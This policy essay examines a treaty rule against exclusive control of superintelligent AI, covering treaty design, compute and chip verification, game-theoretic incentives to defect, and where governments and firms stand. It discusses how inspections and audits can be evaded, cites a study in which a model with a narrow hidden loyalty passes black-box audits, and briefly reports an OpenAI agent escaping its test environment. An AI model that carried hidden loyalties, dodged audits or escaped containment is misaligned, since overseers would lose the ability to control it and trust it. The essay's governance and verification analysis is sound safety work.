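The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. Forethought concedes that this choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. For someone in Nigeria, it may make little difference whether one foreign government or nine decide what a superintelligent system does. Nine governments could comply with a ban on exclusive control and still shut out everyone else. The seabed rule is stricter, because if nine states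 jointly claimed part of the ocean floor, each would be breaking Article 137.

Companies object to shared monopolies for a different reason. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the view that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" and wants a balance of power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, also says that competition helps prevent such a concentration. Meta and OpenAI have an interest in this argument because they would lose their independence at the frontier under a monopoly. The argument also assumes that competitors stay close to each other, whereas the case for a special rule begins with the possibility that one pulls far ahead.

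One argument for the club is that the likely alternative is control by one government or company that need not consult anyone. Nine governments with real vetoes could stop any one of their leaders from using the system to become a dictator, which would also protect outsiders. A leader who wanted the AI to be secretly loyal to them would have to deceive the other eight governments.

A club can also admit more members. In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister complained at the United Nations that a small group of countries was running Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty then had 14 voting members. It now has 29, including China, India and Brazil. But the older members gave up little by admitting them, because nobody was making money from the continent's minerals, whereas the members of an AI club would give up a share of enormous wealth and power.

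The defence is convincing only if members cannot shut out applicants or cancel what they have promised to outsiders. Under the draft treaty, members with two-thirds of the votes could refuse an applicant, declare a country no longer in good standing, or amend the treaty to abolish the reserved 10%. The treaty promises new, definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but outsiders might have no bargaining power left by then. It would be safer to require the consent of most outside countries before anyone could reduce their share, and to settle the later arrangements before AGI exists.

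*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes bypassing the club with a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. This answers the complaint about representation better, but unless the assembly also held some of the keys, it would depend on governments and companies to obey it.

### An illustrative treaty article

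A non-appropriation rule for superintelligence could be quite short. The following text is only an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

> (1) No State and no natural or juridical person may acquire or exercise exclusive control over a superintelligent system by title, contract, secrecy or any other means. (2) States or persons that act in concert count as one, unless every State that accepts the safety rules in Annex A may join them on equal terms. (3) Each Party shall ensure that persons under its jurisdiction comply with this article. (4) The operator of a superintelligent system shall share its benefits with all States as Annex B provides. (5) This article does not require anyone to publish weights or give access to dangerous capabilities.

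Most of the difficulty is in the definitions:

| Phrase | What the treaty would have to define | A case that tests the definition |
|---|---|---|
| "superintelligent system" | A limit on training compute, a test of abilities, or both; whether copies and successors count | A new method produces the same abilities with a tenth of the compute |
| "exclusive control" | Which decisions matter, and how many independent parties must consent to each | One government cannot start a training run alone but can veto everyone else's |
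| "any other means" | Whether the rule covers control that leaves no contract or share register | An executive has the AI trained to obey a secret instruction |
| "act in concert" | When separate bodies are really under common direction | Three companies work for one defence ministry and follow its orders |
| "under its jurisdiction" | Whether a state answers for its companies, its territory, or both | An American company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates |
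| "benefits" | Profit, access to the system, or knowledge; and how to measure each | A government project earns no profit but designs new medicines |
| "dangerous capabilities" | Who decides that a capability is too dangerous to share | The operator calls a profitable chemical process a weapons risk |

The definition of exclusive control should probably treat starting and stopping differently. If every training run needed the consent of several parties but any one of them could halt it, no party could proceed alone. But a single party could also block the project, or threaten to unless the others paid it. Bostrom's keys suggest a compromise in which halting the system takes several parties, but fewer than starting it.

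Paragraph 2 is meant to deal with clubs, and Intelsat for AGI would fail it as drafted. The nine founders would count as one actor because they run a single project, and a newcomer could not join on equal terms because 52% of the equity is reserved for the United States. Dropping the reservation would not settle what "equal" means. If every country could buy votes at the same price, the richest would buy most of them. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes were allocated by population, India and China would together hold more than a third, enough to block any decision that needed two-thirds.

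## Could outsiders verify that nobody holds exclusive control?

Control of an AI system is harder to observe than control of a mining ship or a Moon base, because it depends on who has access, whose instructions the system follows, and who has the authority to change them. A data centre looks the same from outside whether one person commands the system in it or nine governments have to agree on its instructions. A ship mining the seabed or a base on the Moon is visible, and its owner is usually easy to identify. In Antarctica, observers can settle most questions by inspecting a station.

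Outsiders would need evidence for three claims, each harder to check than the one before:

- nobody is carrying out a large training run in secret;
- the systems that companies and governments have declared are where, and what, their owners say;
- no single party can direct those systems alone.

Research on verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, deals mostly with secret training and false declarations, and much less with who controls the systems.

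### A draft with inspectors in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, includes detailed inspection rules for a ban on superintelligence. A rule against exclusive control would need similar inspections, because nobody can share decisions about a system they don't know exists.

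The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must report it in advance, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

Nobody knows the right limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits and describes them as guesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that other proposals would start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

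The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters and submit a register of locations and serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

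### Looking for hidden chips

Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-speed memory. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

For the chips already in use, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

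Outsiders could then look for buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

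Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads day and night.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with about 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

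The table shows how long a hidden site would need for a training run that reaches the MIRI draft's limit, and for one that reaches 10²⁷ operations, the threshold above which MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would require approval. The estimates assume, as the draft does, that chips run at half their maximum speed. They also assume that large clusters lose no efficiency.

| Size of hidden site (H100s) | Would outsiders notice it? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
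|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost certainly not | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Unlikely; it fits in a container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Perhaps, but it resembles ordinary buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very probably | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site near the limit of detection could break the MIRI draft's ban in a little over a day, but would need about three years to reach the higher limit. So for now, outsiders could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly training a system at the largest scale, but much less confident about smaller systems. A government could also split one training run between several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that advances in this technique may make it hard to exempt even sites with a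 few hundred chips.

### People who might talk

Staff on a secret project could also expose it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family.

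Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a project when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that somebody does so within a year is about 92%. With 20 people it is under 10%. These figures are invented, but the problem is real, because AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. Scher notes that once AI can do most of that work, a covert project needs chips but hardly any experts. Whistleblowing would then be least likely to expose a project at about the time when the danger of exclusive control was greatest.

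Tips are useful only if somebody can follow them up. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever used that right, but inspecting only declared sites is risky. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

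### Are the declared chips really there?

An inspector at a declared data centre would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, but copied serial numbers could defeat this check. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and confirm the identity of whoever is showing them round.

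A regulator could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy for inspection. If a company has secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the sold chips. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the disruption would be small.

A third method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 500 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version.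 The method doesn't work while a chip is in a box, and a capable opponent might manipulate the network or take over one of the servers.

Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce any of these checks within about a year. They designed the checks for American export controls, under which the seller can make inspection a condition of sale. A treaty would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself, over which the United States has no such leverage.

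### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to check what they are computing. The owner saves copies of the model at intervals during training and declares which programs it ran, on what data and for how long. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculation on machines they trust, and compare the results with the saved copies. They then use power meters to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that total, the owner has to explain the rest.

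Measurement error leaves some room for cheating. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 2% error could hide the work of 2,000. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that small uses of a frontier model could go unnoticed this way. They describe six separate layers of checks. Three rely on hardware, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but cheats could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

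In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Engineers might need only months to design and build monitoring devices that attach to existing networks. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones.

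Monitoring some sites well reveals nothing about the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concedes that governments could continue an AI race in data centres that lack the devices it describes.

### Who can give the orders?

Even if inspectors found every large data centre and confirmed what each one was running, they might not know whether one minister or executive could take command. Baker and colleagues design their checks for rules on models, data and code, and say that these do not necessarily cover a company's ownership structure. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a UN advisory board's brief on verification, which lists how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety, but not who controls it.

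There are at least four ways to look for an answer:

| Method | What it could show | Status in December 2026 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys | That several parties must agree to unlock the weights | The mathematics exists; its use for jointly held frontier weights is a design | A second copy of the weights |
| Multi-party approval | That several parties agreed to a training run | Design | What the owner does with the finished model |
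| Audits of what a model obeys | Signs of hidden loyalty to one person or group | Early research | A loyalty that appears only in rare situations |
| Outside evaluators inside firms | Who can change the model and overrule others | Temporary, voluntary reviews exist; permanent posts with full access are a design | Government programmes that keep them out |

Split keys are the easiest of these to test. If unlocking the weights takes six of nine governments, as in MacAskill's plan, inspectors could ask five of them to try unlocking the weights, and check that they fail. But this shows only that one copy is locked. To rule out another copy, inspectors would have to monitor the chips from before training began. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring devices might eventually make this possible by keeping the weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could decrypt them. Nobody has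 shown that this scheme would withstand a determined government.

When several parties must approve a training run, they can help verify compliance themselves. If China's signature is required, for example, China knows whether anyone asked for it. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources already verifiable, because joint institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they contributed. A rule that requires shared control should therefore be easier to check than one that leaves each company independent and relies on outside inspectors.

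Countries with no role in approving large runs would have to trust the others that nobody holds exclusive control. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China both approve large runs and initially make up the whole executive council. The council must approve challenge inspections, generally by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has a council of 15, which can order an inspection by majority vote. That would be much better for other countries, and correspondingly harder for the two leading powers to accept.

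### Can an audit find a hidden master?

Who formally approves a run matters little if the developer has trained the model to obey someone else. Outside evaluators can usually only question a model and read its answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a model with a narrow hidden loyalty can pass such audits. This is unsurprising because an auditor who doesn't know when the loyalty takes effect has to come across the right situation by chance.

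Auditors with access to the weights and training data could look for direct evidence of a hidden loyalty by searching for training examples that taught the model to favour one person, or by comparing the model with copies from earlier in training. But they have no accepted way yet to read a model's loyalties from its weights, and methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with missile inspections, in which experts used neutron measurements to tell one type of missile from another. An audit of a model might therefore catch a hidden loyalty, but a clean result would be weak evidence that there was none.

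Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more about the people there, such as which employees can change the model's weights, who can alter its instructions without a second person's approval, and whether the board's decisions take effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing similar inspectors at AI companies.

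Outside checks so far have been more limited. METR's review of Anthropic gave outsiders access to internal data and staff, but it covered the pace of research, not who could take control. The newsletter writer tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Safety testing does not necessarily reveal who can command a model either.

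Verification is harder when a government holds the system. An evaluator refused access by a company can ask regulators or courts for help, but one refused by a defence ministry has nobody to appeal to. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centres, and rely more on automated checks there. This concession is sensible if the aim is to get governments to sign, but a state that wanted exclusive control would put its system at such a site.

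### Cheaper training and better algorithms

Any limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would match a run of 10²⁴ today, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. In a little over six years, 10²⁴ operations would do what 10²⁷ do now. Better and cheaper chips make the problem worse, since the same computing power fits into a smaller building.

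One reply is to keep lowering the limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months, and the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. But enforcing lower limits requires finding smaller sites, which outsiders cannot do.

The draft would also restrict the research itself. Scher reports that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than 8 H100s, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory might still need a large cluster to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

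A ban on superintelligence fails if anyone builds a superintelligent system, but a rule against exclusive control fails only if a hidden system is strong enough to overrule the shared ones. Better algorithms that strengthened a hidden system would also help the shared project, which might have a thousand times as many chips. The shared project would have to keep advancing to preserve this advantage. If its members paused for two years to work on safety, a hidden rival could catch up, and they would have to decide whether to take that risk without knowing whether a rival existed.

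### Theft

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't need to train one, so all the methods for finding secret training runs would miss the theft. The thief would need chips to use the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Scher expects that corporate security would not withstand a well-resourced government, so such a theft is plausible.

Theft would end the original holder's exclusive control without producing shared control, because the thief would have sole command of its own copy and could use it without any approval procedure or split key. If the original holder were a company bound by the rule and the thief were a government that ignored it, the theft could leave the world worse off.

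The natural defence would be to encrypt the weights so that they work only on monitored chips, but this technology exists only as a design. It would also not disable copies that had already been stolen. This objection to verification is the hardest to answer, and better detection of data centres would not help much.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspections can also make theft and attacks easier. An inspector who can read a company's code can remember it. A map of a country's data centres is useful to anyone who wants to attack them, just as the survey of Soviet nuclear plants that the Baruch Plan required would have been useful to an attacker. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

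The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site and provides for a log of which data they have looked at. These ordinary precautions do not stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

A better method uses cryptography. While a system is running, the owner's equipment calculates a short string of characters from the data and gives it to the inspectors. The string reveals nothing useful about the data, but even a tiny change to the data would produce a different string. Later, the owner takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. A computer there recalculates the string to confirm that the data is unchanged, runs the inspectors' test on it, and gives both sides only the result. This keeps the model secret from the inspectors and the details of the test secret from the owner, who could otherwise prepare for it.

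Parts of this verification already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran checks on private data from more than one organisation without revealing it. He thinks companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today for commercial models. However, the security features in current chips were not designed to resist a great power, and he would not rely on them to protect state secrets. A neutral data centre could protect such secrets, but it needs a few more years of research and engineering.

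These methods largely answer the objection about secrecy when outsiders want to check a model or its training data. For example, a computer can confirm that a model contains no forbidden data without showing anybody the data. The methods are less useful for finding out who is in command, because a computer cannot confirm that a general has no private channel to the engineers. To check that, outsiders would need to talk to the engineers, read the standing orders and see who holds the passwords, and a government might guard that information even more closely than the model's weights.

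## Would the leading states and firms join, and what would stop them from defecting?

Inspectors can expose breaches of a rule against exclusive control, but they cannot give anyone a reason to sign or keep it. The rule would matter most to the United States, China and their leading AI companies, which also have the most to gain from defecting. Defecting means breaking or leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, to get an advantage over those who keep it.

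### Ostrom's eight conditions

Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities share a pasture or an irrigation canal for centuries while others ruin theirs. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, has had written rules for its alpine meadows since 1483. A 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily count the cows.

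A rule against exclusive control of frontier AI would tempt parties to defect, much as a shared pasture tempts herders to overgraze. Every party would benefit from the others keeping the rule, but each might benefit more by secretly breaking it.

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Inspectors can count chips, but weights are easy to copy and governments have not agreed what counts as superintelligence | Partly |
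| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits on training compute go out of date as algorithms improve | Partly |
| People whom the rules affect can help to change them | AI affects nearly everyone, but a few boards and governments decide | No |
| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Outsiders can find most large data centres, but not who commands the systems inside | Partly |
| Penalties that start small and grow | One successful breach could be decisive | No |
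| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but no court could rule on a dispute | Barely |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down | Partly |
| Small groups nested inside larger ones | Governments can regulate companies, but no international body regulates governments | Partly |

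Governments could fix some of these failures. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, so an exemption from competition law would help. Wider participation is harder to arrange, but a treaty could at least give other countries votes.

The condition on penalties is the one that AI might never meet. In the communities Ostrom studied, the first fine was usually a small fraction of what an offender could gain. It reminded the offender that the neighbours were watching and showed everyone else that they were not fools to comply. Repeat offenders could face larger penalties. But a developer that used a secret training run to become unstoppable would never have to commit a second offence. The parties would therefore need to impose severe penalties for a first offence, probably on ambiguous evidence.

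Ostrom did not claim that all eight conditions were necessary, and she studied villages and irrigation districts, not great powers. The villagers also expected their grandchildren to use the same meadows. A government that expects AI to change everything within a few years has less reason to think that far ahead.

### A repeated game with an escape

Game theorists use a simple model to show why looking ahead matters. Two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and each earns 3 in every round in which both keep their agreement. A party that cheats earns 5 in that round but only 1 in each later round, because the other party permanently stops cooperating.

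Let d be the value of the next round as a fraction of the value of this one. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

So a party keeps the agreement if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. If a round is a year, nearly every government meets that condition.

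Now suppose that a cheat has some chance of escaping punishment for good. It might do so because nobody notices, or because it has become too strong to punish by the time they do. Call this probability q, and suppose that a cheat who escapes earns 10 in every later round. Its average income in later rounds is then 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q, and cooperation requires

d ≥ 2/(4 − 9q).

If the chance of escape, q, is 10%, d must be at least 0.65. If q is 20%, d must be at least 0.91, which corresponds to discounting the future by about 10% a year. Once q reaches 2/9, or about 22%, no degree of patience is enough to sustain cooperation, because a cheat can expect an average of 3 a round, the same as from cooperating, plus the extra gain in the first round.

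Patience normally supports cooperation because the punishment for cheating lasts much longer than the gain. But the gain from an irreversible lead may last forever too, so above 22%, a government that cares more about the distant future has more reason to cheat.

The value of d also depends on how likely a next round is. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year and sees a 10% chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway has a d of about 0.86. That is enough when the chance of escape is 10% but not when it is 20%.

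The payoffs are invented, so the 22% has no significance in itself. The model is more useful for comparing ways to make cooperation last:

| Version of the game | d needed if q = 0 | d needed if q = 0.1 | d needed if q = 0.2 | Cooperation fails at any d once q reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 22% |
| Cooperation pays 4 a round | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 33% |
| Punishment leaves the cheat with nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 30% |
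| A successful escape earns 20 a round | 0.50 | 0.95 | Impossible | 11% |
| Half of all escapes end in disaster and earn nothing | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 50% |

In this example, raising the reward for cooperation by 1 deters defection more than raising the punishment by 1. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize, which a ruler who expects to control the whole world might put much higher than 20. The last row shows that a leader who thinks a hastily built superintelligence would probably escape human control has much less reason to build one secretly. Beliefs about misalignment may therefore affect compliance as much as inspections do.

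### How a race erodes safety

A defector would also have to hurry, and might neglect safety as a result. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its system causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

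Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The leader then succeeds half the time, and the follower gets 60% of the prize when it does, so staying behind is worth 0.3 to the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would make overtaking worth slightly less than 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking.

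Benefit sharing can therefore improve safety. In this example, a binding promise that the loser will receive 60% of what the winner gets would reduce enmity from 1 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. The promise would have to be credible before the race ended.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Inspections could therefore increase the danger, because a follower could learn from an inspector's report exactly how much safety it would have to give up to overtake. However, teams in the model cannot make agreements. Inspections that allowed both sides to slow down together could reduce the danger even though they revealed who was ahead.

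The model also assumes a single race with one finish, whereas AI companies release a series of systems and can learn from each other's accidents. It treats safety only as something that slows developers down, although customers will not pay much for a system that ignores instructions. These simplifications make the model too pessimistic about ordinary commercial competition, but they matter less near the end of a race that both sides expect to be decisive.

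### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might be able to restrain the leader without its consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, move to open attacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because each could disrupt the others' projects and none would willingly accept another's dominance. They recommend making the threats explicit and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

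In the repeated game, a threat of sabotage reduces the chance of escape. If rivals could stop half the attempts that would otherwise succeed, a 20% chance of escape would fall to 10%, and the patience required would fall from 0.91 to 0.65. This would matter most if the leader refused to sign anything.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate from its submarines, so it can wait. A saboteur has to act before the rival's system is strong enough to defend itself, and so needs to know how far the project has got. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not a better algorithm or a decision to use an existing model for AI research. A government that misjudged the timing might start a war over an ordinary commercial product, or act too late to have any effect.

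Sabotage also causes only a limited delay. A bomb can destroy a data centre, but the developer probably has copies of the weights elsewhere. The leader may also be better at cyberattack and cyberdefence because it has the best AI. A government that bombed a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be attacking a nuclear power, so others might not believe its threat until the danger was obvious to everyone, and by then the attack might be useless.

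Deterrence is a crude substitute for a non-appropriation principle, and only the few states able to carry out sabotage would have any say. Those states would have as much reason to attack a shared project that excluded them as a national one. If nine American allies built superintelligence together, China could regard their project much as it would an American one. A treaty could use fear of such a project to attract members, since joining would be a state's best protection against it and would remove the state's reason to attack.

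### Where governments stand

In September 2026 Finland and Norway published the clearest international statement so far on control of AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. (Aguirre counts 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The signatories want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control". They call for mandatory testing of models before release, common standards, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

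The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of the nine founders that MacAskill proposed for Intelsat for AGI. Dutch support could also make the call harder to ignore, because ASML is a Dutch company. But neither the United States nor China has signed, and the signatories do not ask any company or government to share decisions about its systems.

President Donald Trump rejected international control of AI the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for the technology, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). He also promised not to stifle AI's growth and said the United States would keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

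A week later Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Board oversight may restrain a reckless executive, but it leaves control inside the company.

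The American government has been more willing to talk to China than to the UN. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned it.

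An incident channel can help a government whose networks are under attack from another country's AI find out quickly whether anyone ordered the attack. It could also become a low-cost way to settle disputes, which is one of the conditions on Ostrom's list. But two governments can use it for years while each keeps exclusive control of its own systems.

China's public language is closer to common heritage. The foreign ministry spokesperson who said that major countries should not own AI was repeating a familiar Chinese theme. In Beijing Review's *AI for the common good* (2026), the sociologist Edemilson Paraná writes that Xi wants AI to serve humanity, advance shared prosperity and help developing countries build up their own technology. Paraná goes further and suggests that public or multilateral bodies could support some computing capacity and general-purpose models. His article shows that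 a Chinese state magazine will publish these ideas, but he works at University College Dublin, so it doesn't show what China would sign.

A country that is behind in AI has good reason to say that nobody should own the most advanced systems. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which is a real concession, but it also wins them customers from American companies with closed models. A better test of China's willingness to share control would be an offer to let foreigners vote on the next training run in a Chinese data centre, which China has not publicly made.

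On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" to formalize the general agreement about human control, to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the leading states. A duty of human oversight would not by itself prevent exclusive control, but independent checks would help inspectors enforce a later rule against it.

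### Where the companies stand

Nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, joined nine governments in signing Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments include Britain, France and Japan, but again not the United States or China, and Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories say that no single country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Developers promise to support evaluations by independent experts where appropriate, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control". The shutdown promise does not give anyone outside a company the power to shut down its models.

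On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or include a penalty for violations.

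A limit like this could weaken exclusive control even if it didn't explicitly address control. If no company could pass a threshold until safeguards were ready, the leader would wait there while others caught up, and a single winner would stand to gain less. OpenAI also argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and says the competitive disadvantage is real.

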